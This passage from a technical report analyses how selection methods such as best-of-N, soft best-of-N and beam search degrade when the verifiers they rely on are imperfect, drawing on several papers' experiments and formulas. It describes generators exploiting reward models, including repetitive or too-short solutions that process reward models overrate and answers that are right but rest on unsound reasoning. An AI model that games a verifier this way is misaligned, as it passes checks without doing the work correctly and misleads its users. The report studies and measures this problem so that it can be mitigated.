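Accuracy peaks where its slope is zero, which happens when (N + 50) = 5(N + 1), or N = 11.25. The best whole number of samples is 11, which gives 82.7% accuracy, compared with 49.0% for a single sample. Accuracy falls to 73.0% at N = 50 and 52.3% at N = 1,000, and approaches 50% as N grows.

The function f can have more than one peak or trough, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one for any bounded true reward. For example, if r(u) = u − u^10 + u^1000, then f(N) = N/(N + 1) − N/(N + 10) + N/(N + 1000), which rises to 52% at N = 3, falls to 17% near N = 90 and passes 52% again at about N = 1,060. With this verifier, a user who stopped at the first peak would miss the 91% accuracy available at 10,000 samples. The function has only one peak if r(u) rises and then falls once, as in the previous example, but a user needs labelled answers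 to know whether r(u) has this shape.

### Tuning N from labelled answers

HedgeTune, the tuning method in the same paper, solves the threshold condition numerically:

1. Collect a set of answers, each with a verifier score and a true reward.
2. Convert the verifier scores to percentiles within the set.
3. For a trial value of N, approximate the integral in the condition by a sum over the answers.
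4. Adjust N with a standard root-finding method until the sum is zero, then round to a whole number.

The method doesn't need the generator's probabilities, and it is calibrated only once. The hard part is getting the true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a judge model, or a better reward model that would take too much computation to run on every answer. The chosen N is then only as good as whichever model is used. An answer checker would be enough for mathematics problems with known solutions.

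The labelled set has to be much larger than N, as with any best-of-N curve computed from a pool. At N = 100, 63% of winning answers come from the top 1% of scores, and a set of 1,000 has only ten answers in that range.

A user with such labels could also compute the whole best-of-N curve by the subset-counting method and take its highest point. This uses the same information and would reveal any second peak. Khalaf and colleagues themselves note that an ordinary search over settings can find a good operating point.

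The same approach tunes two other selection methods. One of them, soft best-of-N, samples N answers and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the answer's score percentile. At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. If three candidates are at percentiles 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99 and λ is 10, their chances of selection are about 1%, 29% and 71%. At the best λ, favoring the higher-scored candidates in a set slightly more would no longer raise the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee about the shape of the curve doesn't cover soft best-of-N, and that tuning it is numerically less stable.

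Best-of-Poisson draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, samples that many answers and submits the highest-scoring one. It has one continuous setting, μ, whereas soft best-of-N has two. For a given average percentile, its KL from the generator is within 0.007 of the lowest that any method could achieve, so it closely approximates the model that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would ideally produce. However, its expected true reward can't exceed that of the best fixed N, because it is an average of f(N) over the random values of N.

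### What tuning gained

Khalaf and colleagues first tested the method on an error they had constructed. A small model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and a reward model's scores for them served as the true reward. The verifier used the same scores but reversed their order at the top of the range. Even when only the top 5% were reversed, soft best-of-N with the best λ gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N at the same N, from about N = 50 onwards. Keeping N at the threshold would also have avoided much of the loss.

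In a second test, closer to practice, Khalaf and colleagues trained verifiers of 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels deliberately made wrong. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the true reward rose and then fell. In those runs, soft best-of-N with a suitable λ reached the peak value without the later decline. Where the verifier disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the verifier.

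In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried soft selection on a model that controls a simulated robot arm. At each decision, the model proposed N short sequences of movements, and a verifier simulated each one and scored it for progress and safety. They introduced one of three errors into the verifier's simulation: random noise in object positions, an arm that responded too weakly, or one that responded too strongly. They ran each of 60 task settings ten times with N fixed at 75 and tried four values of β, the strength of soft selection (their equivalent of λ).

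| Verifier error | Best-of-75, safe completion | Best soft setting | Soft selection, safe completion | Safety violations, best-of-75 → soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | β = 16 | 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | β = 8 | 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Noisy positions | 44.5% | β = 2 | 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

A single unchecked proposal completed the task safely 43.8% of the time. With 600 runs per figure, the difference between two figures has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points if the runs are independent, so even the largest gains in safe completion could partly be luck. The table also reports the best of four settings, chosen on the same runs used to compare them, which biases the results in favor of soft selection. Khattar and colleagues call the improvement modest and note that no single β was best for both measures under every type of error, so a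 user who doesn't know what kind of mistakes a verifier makes would not know which β to choose.

There was also little decline to prevent on average. Across all tasks and errors, best-of-75 had a safe completion rate of 47.0%, higher than that of a single proposal but lower than the 49.8% reached with a verifier that had no simulation error. The clear declines were in particular groups of tasks, which the team chose after seeing the results. In one of these groups, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75.

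### Whether a tuned setting carries over

The best N depends on the generator, the verifier and the problems. Suppose a user tunes N on the invented verifier above, whose scores become unreliable in roughly the top few percent. On a second set of problems, the same verifier's scores are unreliable only in a much thinner slice at the top, with r(u) = u − ½u^500, and the best N is 33.

| | N = 1 | N = 11 | N = 33 | N = 1,000 |
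|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 49.0% | 82.7% | 77.2% | 52.3% |
| Second set | 49.9% | 90.6% | 94.0% | 66.6% |

In these examples, using the N from the wrong set loses 3 to 6 points, while sampling 1,000 answers loses 27 to 30, so a roughly right limit is useful even when it comes from the wrong problems. The limit would be more dangerous if the verifier did worse than chance on the second set, because extra samples would then lower accuracy from the start. One of the reward models that Frick and colleagues tested did worse than chance on programming tasks.

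Khattar and colleagues tested transfer directly, though for different parameters, the weights that the verifier gave to safety and progress. They adjusted these weights using three task settings and then ran the robot on the other 57. With the adjusted weights, safe completion rose slightly, from 52.3% to 53.9%, when the simulated arm was too strong. When the arm was too weak, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8%, and violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. The adjusted version also chose more sharply among candidates than the version used for fitting, so the poor result may not come from the weights alone.

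Even within one set of problems, the best N is larger where the verifier's top scores are reliable and smaller where they are not, so a single N is a compromise. The accuracy curve averages over both kinds of problem, and a user facing a new problem has no labels to show which kind it is. A fixed limit also misses correct answers that a wider search would have found. Majority voting and pessimistic selection try to use those answers by changing how the system chooses.

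## When search prunes partial solutions

Best-of-N and resampling until acceptance apply the verifier only to finished answers, but step-level beam search applies it after every step, so the verifier has many more chances to favour a wrong candidate. If the search discards the only partial solution that could have led to the correct answer, no later step can recover it.

### What pruning gains

Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the generator gets each step right half the time. A complete solution is then correct once in 1,024 tries on average, so sampling eight gives a coverage of 0.8%. Now suppose a search samples eight candidates for each step and always keeps a correct one if there is one. It generates the same amount of text but reaches the right answer 96% of the time, because it needs only one correct candidate at each step. If the verifier wrongly discards the correct candidates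 at one step in ten, that figure drops to 34%.

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove a general form of this advantage in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*. The number of samples best-of-N needs can grow exponentially with the length of the solution, while their beam search needs only polynomially many to keep the correct path. Their search ranks partial solutions by how likely the generator is to write them and uses a reward model only to choose among the finished answers. The guarantee requires the correct solution to rank above every alternative by this likelihood at every length. They also construct a case where this condition fails and a search that keeps one partial solution loses the correct path at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

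### Solutions that exploited the reward model

In 2024, Snell and colleagues compared step-level beam search with best-of-N on 500 MATH problems. They had abandoned the PRM trained on human labels and instead used one trained on PaLM 2's own solutions with automated labels. Beam search was clearly more accurate at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew towards 256 solutions, and it often did worse than best-of-N. They also tried lookahead search, which continues each partial solution for up to three more steps before scoring it. It generally did worse than the other methods for the same computation, even though looking ahead should make the scores more accurate.

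Some of the solutions these searches produced ended in repetitive steps, and others were only one or two steps long. Snell and colleagues took both as signs that the search was exploiting the PRM. In one of their beam search examples, the solution reaches the correct answer, 1600, and then restates it several times, and the PRM scores every restatement above 0.9. The repetition does no harm there, but it shows that the PRM could score empty steps as highly as useful ones. They gave examples but no count, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy these solutions explain.

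The results also varied across five difficulty groups, which the team formed by how often the generator solved each problem in 2,048 tries. On the two easiest groups, beam search lost accuracy as the budget rose from 4 to 256 solutions, but best-of-N did not. On the next two groups, beam search was more accurate than best-of-N throughout that range, and on the hardest group no method helped much. Choosing the best method for each group roughly matched the accuracy of best-of-N while using up to four times fewer solutions, not counting the computation needed to estimate difficulty.

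### Coverage that falls behind independent sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling, which draws complete solutions independently. Their generators were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, two open models they trained further on GSM8K or MATH. They used two kinds of verifier. Outcome value models learn from final answers alone and estimate the probability that a partial solution will lead to the correct answer. The other kind, process reward models (PRMs), learned from Math-Shepherd, a public dataset with automated labels for each step. To finish b solutions, beam search sampled 8b candidates at every step and kept b.

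They measured coverage, not selection accuracy, so the final choice among the finished solutions played no part.

On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points when each method finished one solution. Repeated sampling had taken the lead by the time each finished 16 solutions, and it led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search that used the outcome value model at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The table gives the coverage of search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B at each official MATH difficulty level. The models' training data contained no problems from the levels marked "new".

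| Problems | Outcome value model, 1 finished solution | Outcome value model, 32 | PRM, 1 finished solution | PRM, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, new | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
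| Level 5, new | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

At 32 solutions, search does worst on hard and unfamiliar problems, where it should help most. Part of that trend may be a ceiling effect, since two methods that both solve nearly all the easy problems cannot differ much in accuracy on them. The comparison also favors search, which samples eight candidates for every partial solution it keeps and so generates roughly eight times as much text. With equal computation, its early lead would be smaller and its later deficit larger.

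Snell and colleagues saw the opposite trend, with beam search losing accuracy on easy problems, but the two studies used different measures. In the 2024 experiments, the PRM chose the final answer for both methods. Yu, Li and Wang counted every correct answer that repeated sampling produced, including rare ones that an imperfect verifier might never select. The deficits they report apply directly if an exact checker, such as a proof checker, makes the final choice. A user who has only the same imperfect verifier could see a much smaller loss in selection accuracy, or none.

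They also kept eight partial solutions at each step and raised only the number of candidates. Coverage did not improve, and in some cases it fell. Adding independent samples never lowers coverage, but with pruning, a new candidate that the verifier overrates can push out one that would have led to the correct answer.

To find out why searches failed, the team completed each partial solution 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH. They counted it as viable ("valid" in their terms) if any attempt reached the correct answer. With the outcome value model, between 77% and 89% of failures came from selection, meaning that the search had viable candidates at some step and discarded all of them. In the remaining failures, the generator had produced no viable candidates. These shares are approximate because a candidate that succeeds 5% of the time would still fail all 16 attempts in 44% of cases, and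 a flawed candidate counts as viable if one attempt reaches the correct answer by luck.

Yu, Li and Wang tried two remedies, both of which rely less on the verifier's ranking:

- Stochastic selection applies the idea of soft best-of-N to partial solutions, drawing candidates with probability proportional to e^(score/temperature).
- A one-time rollout finishes each partial solution once, scores the finished version with the same verifier, and mixes that score with the original one.

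At each selection step, the search kept 8 of 64 candidates. The table shows how many percentage points each remedy added to the share of steps at which the search kept a viable candidate, when one was available.

| Remedy | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, new | Level 5, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic selection, temperature 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Stochastic selection, temperature 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
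| Stochastic selection, temperature 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| Rollout score only | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

The results at temperature 10 suggest that the verifier ranks candidates poorly. An outcome value model estimates a probability, so its scores should lie roughly between 0 and 1. At that temperature, the highest-scored candidate is then at most 1.1 times as likely to be kept as the lowest-scored one. This is almost a random draw, yet it kept a viable candidate more often than the verifier's ranking did. The measure does favour a random draw, because it requires only one viable candidate among the eight kept. If 8 of the 64 are viable, a random choice of eight includes at least one of them 68% of the time. A verifier's top eight may resemble one another and share the same fault. The team measured these gains at single steps, not over complete searches, so the results don't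 show how much final coverage would improve.

### Final accuracy compared with best-of-N

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, measured selection accuracy on 23 sets of problems, using the open mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the PRM built for it. Best-of-8, using the PRM's score for the last step, averaged 72.7%. Beam search with four partial solutions averaged 71.8% or 71.9%, depending on how it combined the step scores. Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a partial solution by the PRM scores of finished solutions sampled from it, averaged 71.2%. Neither tree search differed significantly from best-of-8 in accuracy, but both generated considerably more text. Coverage with eight samples was 79.8%, so best-of-8 failed to select some correct answers that the generator had already produced.

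Searching harder for high PRM scores did not improve accuracy. A search that kept one partial solution reached 71.6% when it sampled 6 candidates per step and 71.2% when it sampled 20. The team also built a search that kept sampling until the expected improvement in PRM score no longer justified another sample. Its two versions, at 70.5% and 71.4%, were both significantly less accurate than best-of-8.

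The PRM's score correlated with the correctness of the final answer at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues attribute the drop to how the PRM learned to assign credit to steps, but some of it is unavoidable because even a perfect PRM cannot predict early on how the generator will finish. Beam search prunes on these early scores, which best-of-N never uses. The evidence comes from one generator and one PRM, though Cinquin and colleagues expect similar results with other PRMs that have the same weaknesses.

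### A formula for the widest useful search

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, try to calculate how wide a beam search should be. They suppose that a pool holds n candidates, exactly one of them correct. The verifier's score is a candidate's true quality plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the correct candidate's quality is higher than the others' by Δ. The correct candidate's score is a single draw, so on average the noise neither raises nor lowers it. Its rival is the best of n − 1 wrong candidates, and the highest of many noisy scores usually owes part of its height to the noise. For a large pool, this overestimation averages about

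σ√(2 ln(n − 1))

The best wrong candidate catches up with the correct one, on average, when the overestimation equals Δ. Solving for n gives the largest pool that Dalal and colleagues consider useful:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

In their searches, each of k partial solutions gets k continuations, so the pool holds k² candidates. The largest useful k is therefore √n̂, rounded down.

| Δ/σ | Δ²/2σ² | Largest useful pool | Widest useful search |
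|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 2.71 | 16.1 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 91.0 | 9 |

Raising Δ/σ from 2 to 3 makes the useful pool about eleven times as large, which is why Dalal and colleagues recommend improving the verifier before widening the search. The approximation is too high for small pools. With 15 wrong candidates, it puts the overestimation at 2.33σ, but the exact average is 1.74σ. At Δ/σ = 2.33, it takes about 60 wrong candidates, not 15, for the best of them to catch up.

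The more serious weakness is the assumption that the pool contains one correct candidate however large it gets. With Δ/σ = 2.33 and one correct candidate among 16, the correct one scores highest 70% of the time. If the pool grows to 64 and still has only one correct candidate, the rate falls to 50%. If the share of correct candidates stays the same, so that 4 of the 64 are correct, a correct one scores highest 90% of the time. The decline comes from adding only wrong candidates, whereas independent sampling also adds correct ones. With this kind of noise, as in the earlier Gaussian example, a larger pool of independent samples cannot lower accuracy.

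Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that additional correct candidates make selection easier, and they describe their width as a safe minimum. They also say that searching wider degrades performance, but this does not follow from the width being a minimum. The assumption that wider search adds no correct candidates would be realistic if the extra candidates all continued partial solutions that had already gone wrong.

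They tested the argument on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, with search widths from 1 to 4. The scorer was either the generator's own perplexity, which is low when the model assigns a text high probability, or the Math-Shepherd PRM. The table gives the average accuracy over subjects in percent.

| Generator | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
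| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | PRM | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | PRM | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | PRM | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

With the PRM, all three generators were most accurate at width 4, so the experiment found no width at which searching wider with a PRM starts to lower accuracy. Wider searches were impractical because one subject at width 4 took about a week on a single GPU for each run. The results show clearly that a better scorer makes wider search worthwhile. They are weak evidence for the formula, because the team did not measure Δ or σ and inferred the widest useful search from the accuracies themselves.

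The declines in accuracy with perplexity as the scorer are uncertain, since the standard errors for Llama are 1.3 points at width 1 and 3.4 at width 4. If they are real, the formula's assumptions don't explain them. A scorer with no information would choose at random, and accuracy would stay at its width-1 level. A real decline would mean perplexity tends to score wrong steps better than correct ones, perhaps because the wrong steps are fluent or repetitive.

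Dalal and colleagues suggest comparing widths 1 and 2 on a few problems with known answers and checking how far apart the top scores are. On high-school biology, the two highest perplexity scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 selections. A small margin can mean that the scorer's choice is close to random, but it can also mean that the top two candidates are nearly identical.

### How errors build up with depth

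Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, follow the errors through a whole solution and allow for more than one viable candidate. They start with a search that keeps only the top-scored partial solution. For any cutoff score, the search goes wrong if every viable candidate scores below the cutoff and at least one non-viable candidate scores above it. With v viable and w non-viable candidates, the probability of choosing a non-viable one is therefore at least

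Φ(λ/σ)^v × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^w]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x, Γ is the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one before noise, and λ sets the cutoff. The bound holds for every λ. A weak generator makes failure more likely in both factors, because it produces fewer viable candidates and more non-viable ones.

A search has to keep a viable partial solution at every step, so its chances of success multiply across steps. With Δ/σ = 2.33 as before and one viable candidate among 16 at each step, a search that keeps only the top candidate stays on a viable path 70% of the time at one step and 3% of the time over ten. Keeping the top four helps, because the search then loses the viable path only when at least four wrong candidates outscore the viable one. It stays on a viable path 94% of the time at one step, but still only about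 half the time over ten.

The number of chances to fail grows with depth, even if the risk at each step does not. Joo and Klabjan assume that the PRM's errors shrink as a solution nears its end, in line with the correlations that Cinquin and colleagues measured. Joo and Klabjan's bound does not prove that sampling more candidates per step makes failure more common, since a larger pool usually contains more viable candidates too.

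### Maximin search

Their remedy, maximin search, changes only the rule for which partial solutions to keep. It rests on the assumption that a PRM makes similar errors on similar partial solutions, so keeping several near-copies of one overrated solution risks the whole search on a single mistake. Each round has five steps:

1. Sample four continuations of every partial solution that the search has kept, which gives N candidates.
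2. Score each candidate with the PRM, averaging its scores over the steps so far.
3. Compute the similarity of every pair of candidates from the PRM's internal representations, on a scale where identical candidates have similarity 1.
4. Choose the set of N/4 candidates with the highest total score minus B times the square root of the summed similarities within the set.
5. Extend the chosen candidates and repeat.

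The constant B represents how wrong the PRM might be. Joo and Klabjan prove that, under their assumption, the penalty in step 4 equals the largest total error the PRM could make on the set. The rule therefore maximises the worst-case true score, which gives the method its name. It applies the same pessimism to unfinished solutions that other methods apply to finished answers.

Suppose the search keeps two candidates out of three and B is 0.3. The first two score 0.90 and 0.88 and have a similarity of 0.95. The third scores 0.80 and has a similarity of 0.1 with each of the others. The sum of similarities counts each candidate with itself and each pair twice. The two near-copies get 1.78 − 0.3 × √3.9 = 1.19, and the first and third candidates get 1.70 − 0.3 × √2.2 = 1.26. Ordinary beam search would keep the near-copies, but maximin search keeps the first and third.

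Checking every set is impractical because there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 candidates from 64. The algorithm instead replaces the square root with a series of simpler subproblems. For each one, it builds a set one candidate at a time, then swaps candidates in and out while that improves the result. It keeps the set that scores best under the original rule. With N = 16, this added 0.27% to the running time. The team sets B separately for each problem based on how much the PRM's scores vary within a solution, which roughly indicates how unreliable the scores are.

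Joo and Klabjan tested the method with two small generators, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, and a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. They ran it on GSM8K, MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a competition exam with 30 problems a year, with N = 16 and N = 64. They report that maximin search improved on ordinary PRM-guided beam search by 17–35% on average and performed best in 14 of 16 settings.

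Both claims need qualifying. The 14 settings include four ties, so maximin search was the sole winner in ten. The 17–35% gain is relative, not in percentage points, and the accuracies in the paper's table do not reproduce that range. Calculated from the table, the average relative gain is about 17% over all 16 settings and between 3% and 28% for the four combinations of generator and N. Most of this gain comes from AIME, where accuracy is so low that solving between one and two more problems doubles it, from 4.4% to 8.9%. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the average gain is about 2 percentage points. For one AIME setting, the paper's text reports a rise from 6.7% to 13.3%, but its table gives 7.8% and 8.9%.

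The accuracy of ordinary PRM-guided beam search did not fall in these tests either. It was higher with N = 64 than with N = 16 for both generators and all four problem sets. But beam search was often no better than best-of-N. On MATH-500 with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct and N = 64, best-of-N reached 65.8%, beam search 66.4% and maximin search 70.2%.

The team also added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its noise-free accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. The size of that difference is uncertain because accuracies measured on 100 problems have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, but maximin search also lost less accuracy at the highest noise level.

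Maximin search might help because its penalty describes the PRM's errors correctly, or just because it keeps more varied partial solutions. Near-random selection, which has no model of the verifier's errors, also improved pruning in experiments by Yu, Li and Wang. None of the five baselines in Joo and Klabjan's main comparison picked varied partial solutions by simpler means, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

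## Measuring false positives among selected answers

### Why ordinary samples mislead

A developer usually tests a verifier on a random set of labelled answers and counts how many wrong ones it accepts. But a search submits answers with unusually high scores, and it submits one for each problem no matter how hard the problem is. For both reasons, the submitted answers can be worse than the developer would expect from the test.

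In the earlier three-bin example, suppose the verifier accepts everything in the middle and top bins. Wrong answers make up 34% of what it accepts, but best-of-400 submits a wrong answer 63% of the time. About one accepted answer in 120 falls in the top bin, yet that bin supplies 63% of the submitted answers. A developer who labelled 200 accepted answers would see one or two from the top bin, too few to learn much about it.

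Hard problems have a similar effect even if the verifier can only accept or reject. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and the generator solves the easy ones on 80% of tries and the hard ones on 2%. The verifier accepts 90% of correct answers (τ) and 5% of wrong ones (f). If the developer samples each problem once, 7% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the system resamples each problem until the verifier accepts an answer, 37% of the submitted answers are wrong. The error rate rises because hard problems supply only 8% of the accepted answers in the first case but half of the submissions in the second, and 73% of the submissions on hard problems are wrong.

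On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that a judge model accepted patches more readily on easy issues. Forecasts of selection accuracy were off by 5.4 points on average when they used one pair of error rates for all issues, and by 2.7 points when the rates could vary between issues.

Selection doesn't always raise the error rate. If local precision keeps rising up to the highest scores, selected answers are correct more often than accepted answers overall, as happened when the same judge model picked the highest-scoring patch. No fixed correction can turn the ordinary error rate into the rate among selected answers, so the developer has to measure that rate directly.

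### Auditing the submitted answers

The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the generator, the prompt, the verifier, the selection rule and N.
2. Run the whole selection on a random set of problems like those the system will face. Keep the submitted answers, and count separately the problems that got no answer.
3. Check the submitted answers, or a random sample of them, with something stronger than the verifier, such as more tests or expert graders. Hide N and the verifier's scores from the graders.
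4. Report the share of submitted answers that are wrong, with a confidence interval.
5. Repeat at several values of N on the same problems.
6. Start again whenever the generator or the verifier changes.

The intervals are wide at the sample sizes most people can grade. If graders find 30 wrong answers among 100, the 95% interval runs from 22% to 40%. A developer needs about 1,100 independently sampled answers at each of two values of N to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25%. Using the same problems at every N reduces this number because differences in difficulty cancel.

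Graders can also reuse some checks. If the developer adds 100 new answers to a pool of 100, the old winner remains the winner half the time and doesn't need checking again. Sampling from a large pool saves more work. Among 100 answers drawn at random from a pool of 1,000, the winner is one of the pool's top 22 about 90% of the time, and with 200 answers it almost always is. Graders who check the top 22 for each problem therefore cover most of the curve from N = 100 upwards, though the estimates become unreliable as N approaches the pool size.

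The audit should use the generator that people will run. Iyengar used the oldest of 175 software-repair systems to forecast the coverage of the later ones, and every forecast from a small sample was much too low because the later systems were much stronger.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Graders also need to know what counts as wrong. So far, this report has used "false positive" to mean a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Many papers on mathematics use the same term for a solution that reaches the right final answer by faulty reasoning, which this report calls an unsound solution. Graders cannot detect unsound solutions by checking final answers against an answer key. The faulty reasoning doesn't matter to someone who needs only the final answer, but it does matter to someone who needs a proof or wants to train a model on the solution.

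Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, measured accuracy automatically and manually. Under automatic accuracy, a solution is correct if its final answer matches the key. Manual accuracy also requires sound reasoning, which people checked step by step. They failed solutions that skipped an essential step, made a logical error, miscalculated or misunderstood a concept. The solutions came from general-purpose Llama models and Qwen2.5-Math models, which specialise in mathematics. The problems were 100 from MATH, 90 from AIME and 100 from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection.

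| What varied | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| N | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-Math-72B on AIME, using best-of-N or a vote weighted by reward-model scores | Both accuracies generally rose, and the gap between them remained |
| N | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, using two kinds of tree search | Same |
| Generator | Best-of-256 on AIME | Unsound solutions were a much larger share of right answers for the Llama models |
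| Dataset | Best-of-256 with Qwen2.5-Math-72B | The unsound share rose with the difficulty of the dataset |
| Measure | Coverage and best-of-N, with Qwen2.5-Math-72B on AIME | The unsound share was much higher for coverage |

Wider search raised accuracy by both measures, including manual accuracy, but it didn't remove the unsound solutions. The generator's size mattered less than its training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a smaller share of unsound solutions than Llama-3.1-70B, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors. With 90 or 100 problems in each set, one accuracy figure can have a standard error of about 5 points, so the small differences between neighbouring values of N are not informative.

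Coverage also counts false positives, which changes how to read the gaps between coverage and best-of-N in earlier sections. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would be right at least once in 256 tries 23% of the time, and coverage would count the problem as solved. When Wang and colleagues counted only sound solutions, coverage and best-of-N were much closer together, so some of the "correct" candidates that the reward model did not select had unsound reasoning. This probably matters less on easy problems, since Brown and colleagues found sound reasoning in most of the correct GSM8K solutions they read.

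The measured share of unsound solutions depends on how strict the graders are. One problem asked for a term in the continued fraction of the cube root of 2. The solution miscalculated ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as 3.32 rather than about 3.85, but it needed only the whole-number part, so its answer, 3, was still correct. Wang and colleagues use this as an example of an unsound solution, although they allowed graders to overlook minor errors that don't affect the answer.

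Their experiments left out models that write a long chain of reasoning before answering, but other work suggests that such models produce unsound solutions too. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) collected 32 questions that a baseline model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. Unsound solutions made up 4 of 29 for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 for o4-mini, where the denominators are presumably the questions each model answered correctly. The questions were chosen because they tend to produce this failure, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary problems, and 4 of 29 is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 31%.

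In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), humans checked model solutions to 146 problems from olympiads and similar sources. The models had been trained with rewards for the final answer. The final answer was right on 117 problems, but the reasoning was sound on only 58 of those. On the 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 answers were right, and none of those had sound reasoning.

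### Problems that needed many attempts

If a problem needed many attempts before something passed, the answer that passed is more likely to be false. *Mining or Synthesis?*, which studies how to collect training examples by repeated sampling, derives this from Bayes' rule. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, an accepted answer is wrong with probability

f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

This probability doesn't contain the number of attempts, but the user doesn't know p, and repeated failures suggest that it is low.

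The paper makes this precise in two ways, both for a problem on which exactly one of N attempts passed. The simpler one takes 1/N as the true pass rate and solves for p, which gives p = (1/N − f)/(1 − f), or zero if that is negative. Substituting this into the formula gives a false-positive probability of f(N − 1)/(1 − f), up to a maximum of 100%. The more careful one treats every value of p as equally likely beforehand, updates on the single pass, and averages the formula over the updated probabilities. The paper proves that this average always rises with N, and the integral works out to

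fN / (1 + fN)

With f = 5%, the two versions give these probabilities that the one accepted answer is wrong:

| Attempts, with one pass | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple estimate | 5% | 16% | 37% | 79% | 100% |
| Average over p | 9% | 17% | 29% | 44% | 83% |

The simple estimate reaches 100% at 20 attempts, which is too pessimistic, because one pass in 20 is not proof that the generator never solves the problem. The average depends on the assumption that all values of p are equally likely, so the true figures would be higher on a benchmark with many problems that the generator almost never solves.

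To test the prediction, the team had Qwen3-8B write up to eight answers to each problem and checked the final answers against a key. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get a passing answer. In the "2 attempts" group, one of the first two answers passed and the other failed. In the next group, the first two failed and at least one of the following two passed. In the last, the first four failed and at least one of the following four passed. Three people with PhDs in mathematics then graded 100 passing answers from each group, without knowing which group each came from. Two judge models graded 1,000 from each group. The table shows the percentage of passing answers that each grader rejected.

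| Attempts needed | Human graders | 95% interval | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.0 | 20–37 | 11.8 | 6.7 |
| 3–4 | 35.0 | 26–45 | 18.4 | 9.5 |
| 5–8 | 49.0 | 39–59 | 24.4 | 12.6 |

The rise from 28% to 49% is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, though the step from 28% to 35% could be. With f = 16%, the formula gives 24%, 36% and 51% at 2, 3.5 and 6.5 attempts, so a constant error rate could explain most of the rise. This comparison is approximate because the last two groups include problems on which several answers passed.

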